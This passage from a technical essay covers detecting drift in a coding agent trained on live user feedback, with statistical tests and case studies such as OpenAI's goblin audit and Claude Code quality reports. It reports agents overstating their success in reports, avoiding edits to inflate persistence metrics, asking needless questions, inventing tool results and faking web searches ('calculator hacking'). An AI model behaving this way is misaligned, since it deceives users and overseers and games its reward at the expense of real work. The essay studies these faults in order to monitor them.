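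But an objection does not always mean that the agent failed. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, although a language model rated 87.5 percent of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. Correction seems to be a normal part of working with an agent, so a change in the correction rate is more informative than the rate itself.

A session without complaints may also have gone badly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, could find only the problems that developers corrected in conversation. Small errors that they fixed themselves in the editor did not appear in the logs. Sessions can also be missing from the data because the user gave up. The average success rating in SWE-chat was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 65.9 if 10 percent of sessions had gone unrecorded because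 users abandoned them, and each of those scored zero.

Users can also be wrong about whether a tool helps. De Moor and colleagues cite research on early-2025 tools in which experienced developers felt about 20 percent faster but were about 20 percent slower. A policy trained only on users' reactions could get better at making them feel faster even when it slows them down.

### Searching for known faults

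A classifier can find problems that users overlook. Yang and colleagues checked 435 of the reports that agents write about their finished work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 percent of them. Their detector compares each claim with the record of what the agent did. It scored 93.06 percent on macro-F1, an average over faithful and unfaithful reports that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. A baseline that asked the same language model to look for unfaithful claims scored about 13 points lower.

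The definition of the fault strongly affects the measured rate. Baumann and colleagues mention that the research group Transluce found agents overselling their success in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim about the work, which probably explains much of the gap between the two rates. Monitoring therefore needs the same definition and classifier at every checkpoint.

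False alarms also make growth in a rare fault look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If the fault occurs in 2 percent of conversations, the classifier flags 6.7 percent of them. If the fault doubles to 4 percent, it flags 8.4 percent, an increase of only a quarter. Engineers can correct for this if they know both error rates, which requires people to check a fresh sample of conversations from time to time.

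### Catching a falling edit rate

Composer 1.5's A/B test measured both a delayed outcome (edits persisted 2.28 percent more often) and a user reaction (dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent). Very little avoidance would be enough to produce a gain of that size.

Suppose 80 percent of an agent's edits persist, and the agent then stops making 5.7 percent of its edits, all of which had an even chance of persisting. The share that persists rises by 2.28 percent in relative terms, even though the remaining edits are no better and the number of lasting edits falls by 3.6 percent. Dissatisfied follow-ups might also fall if the agent asks reasonable questions instead of making those edits, since a user who answers a question is not complaining.

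Three measurements would have exposed the fault much more clearly:

- **Questions and edits by type of request.** Engineers can compare both rates with the reference checkpoint within hours of a release. A rise in questions on clear requests for code would be the earliest warning.
- **Lasting edits per task.** The denominator has to include tasks in which the agent changed nothing. If the agent is only holding back edits that users would have reverted, this figure stays level while persistence rises. If it is avoiding useful work, the figure falls.
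- **User turns before the first lasting edit.** Some users will answer an unnecessary question and then get their edit. The number of lasting edits does not change in that case, but the user has had to do more to get one.

Dissatisfied follow-ups are still worth tracking alongside these, because they can reveal the opposite fault of editing code when the user only wanted an answer. Naman Jain (2026) writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor similarly looks for consistent movement across several online measures and does not optimise for any single one.

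At least one good measure of useful work should stay out of the reward. Training pushes up whatever the reward measures, whether or not the agent does more useful work, so a rise in a rewarded measure is weak evidence that users are better off. For example, if the reward counts lasting edits, the agent can raise the count by splitting one change into several. The agent has no direct incentive to inflate a measure outside the reward, so engineers can check whether that measure improves along with the rewarded ones.

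The signal should also catch failures that the reward misses. If the reward measures whether edits persist after an hour, measuring whether they persist after a day is a poor check, because both ignore edits that the agent never made. It would be better to have people review a random sample of tasks, including those without edits, and judge whether the user got what they asked for. The reviews lose some independence over time if engineers keep adjusting the reward or choosing checkpoints until the reviews improve. This effect should build up more slowly, though, because engineers make such choices far less often than training updates the weights.

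### Slow signals in a five-hour loop

Delayed outcomes may arrive too late for a model that changes every five hours. In the week it takes to measure seven-day persistence, Cursor could release 33 more checkpoints. Long-term survival takes even longer to measure. In *Will It Survive?*, the lines of code that developers eventually modified had lasted a median of about 40 days.

But much of the useful evidence arrives sooner. Action rates are available immediately, and Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Follow-ups and early reversals can therefore inform the decision about the next checkpoint.

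The slower measures can still catch gradual drift. In the earlier example, where the edit rate falls by 35 percent over a month, it has fallen by only about 10 percent after one week, and engineers can go back to an earlier checkpoint. This requires recording which version produced each edit, so that they can trace a bad result to the right checkpoint.

Teams also need slow measures to test the fast ones. For example, a team can check whether edits that survive an hour usually survive a week, and whether that relationship holds for newer checkpoints. Training may weaken the relationship, particularly if one-hour survival is part of the reward.

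The objection will become stronger as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect some agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They also expect clearer feedback, because the user will be judging a finished result. Until that feedback arrives, engineers will have to rely on action rates, measures of effort and classifiers.

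## Telling a slow change from noise

A measured action rate varies slightly between checkpoints even when the policy stays the same, because each checkpoint answers a different batch of requests. To tell drift from this noise, engineers need to know how large the noise usually is.

Take an agent that edits code in 60 percent of its responses. Engineers measure each checkpoint on 10,000 responses, and the true edit rate falls by one percentage point per checkpoint. The *standard error* is the typical gap between a measured rate and the true one. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent responses, it is

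$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0049$$

or 0.49 points.

### The previous checkpoint or a frozen one

The measured difference between two checkpoints contains the errors of both, so its standard error is larger, at $\sqrt{0.49^2 + 0.49^2} \approx 0.69$ points. Dividing the difference by this standard error gives $z$. If nothing has changed, $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5 percent of the time, so 1.96 is a common alarm threshold.

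When engineers compare each checkpoint with the previous one, every one-point fall gives a $z$ of about 1.4, which raises no alarm. But if they compare the fifth checkpoint with a frozen reference checkpoint from before the fall, the difference is five points and $z$ is about 7, which chance almost never produces.

These figures leave out noise, which would push about 30 percent of the comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints past 1.96 by chance. Engineers would have trouble telling these from false alarms, because an unchanged policy would also set off about seven a month at 144 checkpoints.

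Developers of medical software must also choose which version to compare an update against. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied automatic rules for approving updates to a diagnostic model. One simple rule compares each update with the current version and another compares it with the original, and both allow a small loss on some measures. In simulations, rules without error guarantees regularly let accuracy deteriorate over many approvals, which drug researchers call *bio-creep*. For the coding agent, a rule that allowed a two-point loss against the previous version would pass every one-point step, and the edit rate would reach 40 percent after 20 releases.

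Comparing only with the original version can also miss a decline that follows an improvement. If a useful measure rises from 60 to 70 percent and then falls back to 60, the comparison shows no change. Keeping the best version so far as a second reference would reveal the drop.

The reference also has to be a checkpoint that engineers can still run, because a rate measured in January becomes a worse comparison as users' requests change. Engineers can keep serving that checkpoint to a small share of users, or replay recorded conversations through both it and the current model.

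### Adding up small shortfalls

Comparing one checkpoint with the reference ignores the checkpoints in between. The *cumulative-sum test*, which E. S. Page published in 1954 and which became popular in industrial quality control, uses all of them. It keeps a running total $S$ of how far the observed rate has fallen short of a baseline:

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + \text{baseline} - \text{observed}_k - \text{slack})$$

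The slack is a small shortfall that engineers are willing to ignore at each checkpoint. They raise an alarm when $S$ reaches a chosen level. With a baseline of 60 percent, a slack of 0.5 points and an alarm level of 3 points, the noise-free example goes as follows:

| Checkpoint | Edit rate | $z$ against previous | $z$ against reference | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | – | – | 0 |
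| 1 | 59% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 58% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 57% | 1.4 | 4.3 | **4.5** |
| 4 | 56% | 1.4 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 55% | 1.4 | 7.2 | 12.5 |

The alarm comes at the third checkpoint. The test also works on slower drift, such as the earlier example, where the edit rate lost 0.3 percent of its current value at each checkpoint. Starting from 60 percent, that is a drop of about 0.18 percentage points, and comparing neighbouring checkpoints would give a $z$ of only 0.26. The sum passes 3 at the ninth checkpoint, 45 hours after the drift begins, when the edit rate is still 58.4 percent.

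The floor at zero keeps earlier good results from delaying the alarm. If the agent had spent ten checkpoints at 61 percent before the fall began, $S$ would have dropped to −15 without the floor, and the alarm would have come at the sixth checkpoint of the fall instead of the third. The floor also limits the test to detecting changes in one direction, so engineers need a second sum to catch an agent that starts editing too much.

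Setting the slack and the alarm level means judging which changes matter. A permanent drop of 0.4 points is smaller than the slack, so it adds to the sum only by chance. Lowering the alarm level to 1.5 would bring the alarm forward to the second checkpoint, but by a standard approximation it would also raise the false alarm rate from less than one in a million checkpoints to about one in 2,700.

Those figures assume an exact baseline. If the measured baseline is 0.49 points too high, an ordinary error for 10,000 responses, an unchanged policy will appear to fall short by that much on average, which uses up almost all the slack. A false alarm then occurs about every 50 checkpoints, or 11 days. Engineers should therefore measure the baseline on far more responses than each new checkpoint.

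Alarm settings that work on one model may fail on another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one model and 1 of 18 on the other. A simpler threshold on a different signal caught 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 stable conversations. In a live loop the model keeps changing, so engineers may need to recalibrate the test after a large shift. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly advises that calibration guarantees may need rebuilding after a detector signals a change.

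### Many looks and many metrics

One test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If engineers run $k$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

which is 40 percent for ten tests and over 99.9 percent for the 144 checkpoints in a month. Comparisons with one shared reference are not independent, because an unlucky reading of the reference affects them all, so their false alarms tend to come in runs.

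Splitting the data by request type multiplies the number of tests again. A team that tracks five action rates across ten request types runs 50 tests per checkpoint and should expect 2.5 false alarms each time, or 360 a month.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5 percent among all the planned tests. For 144 tests, the alarm level for $z$ rises from 1.96 to about 3.6, and for 7,200 tests (50 for each checkpoint) it rises to about 4.5. In the example, the comparison with the frozen reference passes 3.6 at the third checkpoint and 4.5 at the fourth, so increasing the number of tests from 144 to 7,200 delays the alarm by only one checkpoint. Comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints stay at 1.4, so the higher alarm levels make them even less likely to detect the change.

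The correction is often stricter than necessary, because related tests tend to fail together. It also requires a fixed number of tests, but a live loop has no planned end. *Anytime-valid* methods avoid this problem by keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set limit, however often engineers check.

One way to build such a method is to treat the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, response by response, that the agent edits less than 60 percent of the time. With a suitably small stake, each edit multiplies the money by 0.984 and each response without an edit multiplies it by 1.024. If the true rate is still 60 percent, the bet is fair:

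$$0.6 \times 0.984 + 0.4 \times 1.024 = 1$$

By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair game has at most a one in 20 chance, or 5 percent, of turning one unit into 20, no matter how long the game lasts. Engineers can therefore check after every response and raise an alarm when the gambler's money reaches 20. In the noise-free example, the gambler has about 8 units after the first checkpoint and passes 20 about 1,500 responses into the second.

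A monitor can run such bets in both directions against every possible rate and keep the rates that no bet has ruled out. The result is a *confidence sequence*, a series of ranges with, say, a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has that chance only for a single look at the data.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared tests for detecting drift in a language model that repeatedly scored a fixed set of answers people had already rated. The tests checked for changes in the gap between the model's scores and the human ratings. When nothing had changed, a $z$-test on recent scores, re-run after every new one, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of streams on one dataset and 67 percent on another. A betting test did so in 3 percent on both. When Li replaced the model with a slightly more lenient version, the betting test detected the change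 in 97 percent of streams on the first dataset and 83 percent on the second. A carefully calibrated relative of the cumulative-sum test detected it in 8 and 40 percent.

Anytime-valid tests can still be slow to detect drift. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates an assistant with a hallucination rate of 28 percent and an alarm threshold of 30 percent. Each week an automatic judge scores 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. While the rate was stable, computing a fresh confidence interval each week raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, and the confidence sequence raised none. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15. The confidence sequence didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55 percent, even though the confidence level was set at only 70 percent.

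Part of this delay arises because the monitor averages over the whole stream, so the good early weeks dilute the bad later ones. Similarly, a gambler with a fixed stake loses money during long stable periods. If the agent makes exactly 6,000 edits in 10,000 responses, the gambler's starting unit shrinks to about 0.15, and the gambler has to win back the loss before an alarm is possible. Adding the cumulative-sum floor prevents this. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the two ideas but acknowledges that the anytime guarantee then no longer strictly holds, so its users have to measure the false-alarm rate on real data.

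### Responses that belong together

The standard error of 0.49 points assumes 10,000 independent responses, but many of them come from the same users and sessions, and an agent that asks a question at one turn may well edit at the next. If this clustering triples the variance of the measured rate, the $z$ for neighbouring checkpoints falls from 1.4 to 0.8, and the $z$ for the fifth checkpoint against the reference falls from 7.2 to 4.1. With the same slack and alarm level, the cumulative-sum test's false-alarm rate rises from less than one in a million checkpoints to about one in 350.

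*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020, published at ICML 2021) is an early treatment of this problem for reinforcement learning. Greenberg and Mannor studied trained agents that no longer learn but whose surroundings may change, for example because gravity increases or movement is penalised more heavily. Rewards within one episode, such as a single attempt at walking, depend on each other and vary in size, but separate episodes are independent.

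Greenberg and Mannor's method uses a set of reference episodes to estimate the average reward at each step and how the steps vary together. It then gives less weight to noisy steps. Suppose reward falls by 1 at each of two independent steps, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 10. A plain sum gives a $z$ of 0.2, because the noisy step contributes nearly all the variance. Weighting each step by the inverse of its variance gives 1.0. Greenberg and Mannor prove that their weighting is optimal if the rewards follow a normal distribution and the average reward falls by the same amount at every step.

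To set the alarm level, they draw whole episodes at random from the reference data, join them into an artificial history and run the complete monitoring procedure on it. They repeat this many times and choose the level at which 5 percent of the histories raise an alarm. This accounts for both repeated checks and dependence within episodes.

The method was tested on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-dimensional cheetah run, and making a humanoid walk. False alarms occurred in close to 5 percent of runs, each 30 or 50 episodes long. The new tests detected every increase in the penalty for movement, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain average missed the increase on the pendulum task even when the penalty tripled. On the cheetah task, a short window of recent episodes was enough to detect a 30 percent increase quickly, but detecting a 10 percent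 increase required a longer window.

The weighting can fail when some rewards fall but the heavily weighted ones rise slightly, as happened with a longer pendulum. Running the new test alongside standard ones solved this with little loss of sensitivity. The method also needs many reference episodes. The main experiments used 3,000 to 10,000, although 300 gave reasonable results on the cheetah task.

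A live training loop is different because training pushes the measured reward up, so a test for falling rewards would probably have missed Composer's falling edit rate. But the same procedure works on any signal that comes in episodes. Engineers could apply it to edits or questions per session, drawing whole sessions from the reference checkpoint's records.

### Changes that an overall figure hides

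A single average can also hide a change that affects only some behaviours. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests for changes in a model's *disposition*, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on subtly harmful medical advice and asked it 282 questions covering seven kinds of tendency. The overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), which could have been noise. But the score for declining unnecessary resources or influence, which Kaplan calls the self-interest score, fell by about 18 points.

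Picking the largest change among seven scores risks a false alarm, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments. The experiments used 30 questions on self-interest and 30 on accepting human oversight, each in six paraphrases, plus 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The self-interest score fell by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. This confirmed the change, but it was smaller than in the first test, as is common when researchers follow up their most striking result.

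Several features of the design would carry over to production monitoring:

- **A null test.** Every model answered all the questions twice. The two sets of answers should differ only by chance, and on self-interest the interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected at the 5 percent level.
- **A stated resolution.** The smallest change that a test detects 80 percent of the time is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest this was about 3 points at best and 11 at worst. In the edit-rate example it is 1.9 points between two checkpoints, and a one-point step would need about 38,000 responses per checkpoint.
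- **Whole questions as the unit.** Correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three, so Kaplan resampled questions together with all their paraphrases.
- **A matched comparison.** The reference was the same model fine-tuned on correct advice, which separated the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

The settings used to run a model can also hide drift. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the self-interest score fell by only 1.2 points if the model reasoned before answering, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower than the reference. Scores for one unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, enough to hide a one-point change if the new checkpoint and the reference ran on different machines.

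Kaplan tested the instrument on two small models that he had deliberately altered, mostly with one training run per condition, using questions that look like tests. His results do not show how well it would work on a commercial agent that changes every few hours.

Li found the same effect of averaging in a different setting. When quality fell in only one topic, a test that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, while separate tests for each topic did. In the edit-rate example, suppose the agent handles ten equally common types of request and the edit rate falls by ten points in one of them. The overall rate then falls by one point, which gives a $z$ of 1.4, but $z$ within that type is about 4.5. If the same loss were spread evenly, $z$ within each type would be only about 0.5. A team therefore needs both the overall rate and the rate for each type, with a correction for the number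 of tests.

Even split rates can miss changes that cancel out. An agent might start asking questions on 5 percent of requests where it used to edit, and start editing on another 5 percent where it used to ask. The edit rate stays the same. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, from November, propose a statistic that would register this swap:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

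Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives on request $x$, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. Engineers estimate $D$ by running both versions on a fixed set of requests and finding the share whose outcome type differs. In the swap example, $D$ is 10 percent. Abbas and colleagues note that $D$ cannot detect a worse answer of the same type, and they recommend scoring correctness separately. Their paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the statistic.

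Language models complicate the count because one version can respond differently to the same request. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts with randomness set to its minimum. The number of distinct answers was still 24 percent of the number of runs for one model and 9 percent for another. Those figures count differences in wording, so outcome types should vary less, but they can still vary a good deal. If an agent has a 60 percent chance of editing on every request, two runs of the same version disagree on 48 percent of requests ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). That version and one with a 55 percent chance of editing disagree on 49 percent, so a five-point drift adds only one point to $D$.

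Running the same version twice reveals this floor. Counting the changes in each direction separately also helps. In this example, 27 percent of requests change from an edit to something else and 22 percent change the other way, and the difference is the five-point fall. $D$ compares consecutive versions, so it can miss a slow drift, just as comparing neighbouring checkpoints can. Catching slow drift also requires counting changes against the frozen reference.

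### Whether the change is bad

Abbas and colleagues stress that a nonzero $D$ is not a failure in itself, because an update may improve outcomes. The same applies to every test here. Tab's apparently beneficial cut in suggestions would have set off an alarm, as would Composer's falling edit rate.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes monitors that raise an alarm only when a chosen measure of risk, such as the error rate, has risen significantly. Changes that leave performance largely intact do not trigger an alarm. For a coding agent, engineers could test whether lasting edits per task have fallen by more than a set tolerance. Besides choosing a confidence level, they would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much of it to tolerate.

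## Finding the cause of a change

An alarm shows that a rate has changed, but not why. Suppose a coding agent's edit rate falls from 60 to 55 percent. Training may have changed the policy. But users may also have started asking more questions about their code, someone may have rewritten the agent's instructions or broken one of its tools, or a new version of the editor may have stopped logging some edits. Changing the reward makes sense only if training caused the fall, because otherwise it could damage a policy that was working well.

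### Comparisons that separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different result when engineers hold the other factors fixed:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **New weights** | Serve the old and new checkpoints to randomly chosen users at the same time, with the same prompts and tools | The two groups' rates differ |
| **Different users or requests** | Replay a fixed set of requests, and split the live rate by type of request | The overall rate moves, but the rate on the fixed set and within each type does not |
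| **Changed prompts or tools** | Run one checkpoint with the old and the new prompts or tools | The rate moves although the weights are the same |
| **Broken measurement** | Apply the current counting method to stored responses, and have people check a sample | Old responses get a different score from before, or people disagree with the count |

Random assignment works because both groups of users meet the same outages, holidays and news. But the test compares everything that differs between the groups. Companies often release a new model together with a new prompt, and an A/B test of the old package against the new one can't show which change mattered. Testing all four combinations can. In this invented example, the figures are edit rates:

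| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 60% | 58% |
| **New weights** | 59% | 50% |

The new weights alone lower the rate by one point and the new prompt alone by two, but together they lower it by ten. Restoring either the old weights or the old prompt reverses most of the drop, so neither is the sole cause.

A replay gives both checkpoints the same requests, which removes chance differences between users. It is also quick because it doesn't require new traffic. However, it can't show how people react to the new responses.

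Splitting the live rate into segments takes even less work, since it needs only existing logs. If the edit rate falls only in one version of the editor, a logging fault is more likely than a change in the policy. The comparison is less reliable when users choose their own segment, as they often do, because people who switch on a setting may also ask for different things.

If the new weights are responsible, engineers still have to find the reward that favoured the behaviour. They can take several responses to the same training task, separate those that show the behaviour from those that don't, and compare the two groups' scores on each part of the reward.

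### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

The most complete public example of such an investigation is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time. Comparing use before and after the launch could not have established the cause, because users and prompts may have changed along with the model.

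With GPT-5.4 the words became more common again, and this time OpenAI split the mentions by segment. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across segments.

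Several explanations were still possible. The Nerdy prompt told the model to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world, which could by itself lead the model to mention goblins. People who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games. But the words had become more common over several model releases, so OpenAI suspected the training.

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses containing either word higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. Differences between users' requests can't explain this result, because the compared responses answered the same tasks.

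OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were. The audit also does not show whether the reward favoured the word itself or a playful style that often came with it. Engineers could test this by replacing only the word "goblin" in a response and scoring it again. Training could make the word more common in either case, because the policy gradient makes the whole rewarded response more likely, including parts that did not raise the reward.

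The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit also grew without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions per 10,000 responses rose from 78 to 156 with the prompt, they would rise from about 1 to 2 without it. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so a reward in one condition can change behaviour in another. A team could miss this if it monitors only the product mode whose reward it changed.

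Reused training data then helped the habit persist. Developers often use responses that a model produced during reinforcement learning for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If some of those examples mention goblins, the next model starts out more likely to mention goblins too. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

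OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. This drop did not require new weights, since replacing every Nerdy response with an ordinary one would have reduced mentions by about two thirds. But GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

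OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward, filtered creature words out of the training data, and added an instruction telling Codex not to use them. The instruction can hide the habit without removing it from the weights, so engineers also need to measure the model without the instruction. The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the habit is strong, but OpenAI does not report a training run that differed only in that reward. Because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, a later decline in creature words would not show how much each measure contributed.

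### Changes around the model in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- **Less thinking by default.** On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. It restored the higher default on 7 April.
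- **Lost reasoning.** From 26 March, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- **Shorter messages.** On 16 April, a new instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

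None of these changes altered the model's weights. Anthropic says its API, which gives developers direct access to the same models, was unaffected. A fault in the weights would have appeared there too.

The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Not all of its staff used the public version of the product, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. One experiment hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

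The instruction to write less was particularly easy to confuse with a change in the weights, because Anthropic released it on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. On one evaluation, the instruction caused a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Because the test changed only the prompt, it could separate the effect of the instruction from that of the new model.

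A widely shared analysis by a user suggested a much larger change in behaviour. LeadDev attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD. A version posted by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and states that Claude produced the analysis from the user's data. It reports that the agent read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. InfoQ (2026) says the symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, but that the account does not verify every claim.

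The weekly figures fit Anthropic's account less well:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 arrives, with a new way of thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Anthropic lowers the default effort |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | The reasoning bug begins |
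| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall happened before 4 March, so none of Anthropic's three changes can have caused that part. Lower effort may have contributed to the smaller decline in March. The February decline may have come from the launch of Opus 4.6, which Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, dates to 9 February. By default, the launch also turned on "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think. The weights and this setting therefore changed together, shortly before the ratio fell.

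The user's work also changed. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one software project. In March, the user ran between five and more than ten at a time across ten projects, and the number of requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. About a quarter of these came from agents that other agents had started, partly for research. If the analysis checked each agent's history separately, it would count an edit as made without reading the file even when another agent had read it.

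Some of the other evidence has a measurement problem. The user wrote a script to catch phrases the agent used to try to stop early, avoid responsibility or ask for needless permission. It caught 173 cases after 8 March and none before. But the user added each phrase in response to a specific incident, and the analysis describes the script as unnecessary in the earlier period, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script wasn't running. Cherny also points out that Claude Code had begun to hide the model's thinking from users, which can make stored transcripts look as if the thinking had disappeared. That could distort estimates of how much the model thought, though not the count of files it read.

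The fall in reading may well have been real, but these logs cannot show how much of it came from the new model, its settings or the user's work. Engineers could find out with a replay, restoring the code as it stood before several February tasks and running the old and new models on those tasks at both effort settings.

### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI has turned replay into a forecasting method, which it calls *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

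1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
4. Add any important discoveries to the list of known misbehaviours, fix the instructions for the language model that grades them, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
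5. After release, apply the same graders to real responses from the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

The evaluation used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, this would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7. OpenAI describes the worst errors as roughly ten times larger. The corrected results for GPT-5.4 range from nearly exact to badly wrong:

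| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation or clarification | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The behaviour in the second row is similar to Composer's fault of asking questions instead of editing, and the method correctly predicted a large fall in its rate. But a lower rate can have drawbacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test of medical conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less than GPT-5.2 and was worse at seeking it when information might be missing. A team that wants fewer unnecessary questions should also replay requests that do need a question.

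The last row is *calculator hacking*, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaved as though it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues found that their automatic search of simulated conversations would have revealed this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour. Finding the behaviour also does not identify the reward that taught it. That would take a comparison like OpenAI's goblin audit, between answers with and without the sham search.

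For GPT-5.4, the method got calculator hacking badly wrong. It forecast a fall to about a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled, making the forecast 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ answers conversations from model $Y$'s deployment, and $r(X)$ for $X$'s actual rate. The forecast error is then a product of two ratios:

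$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

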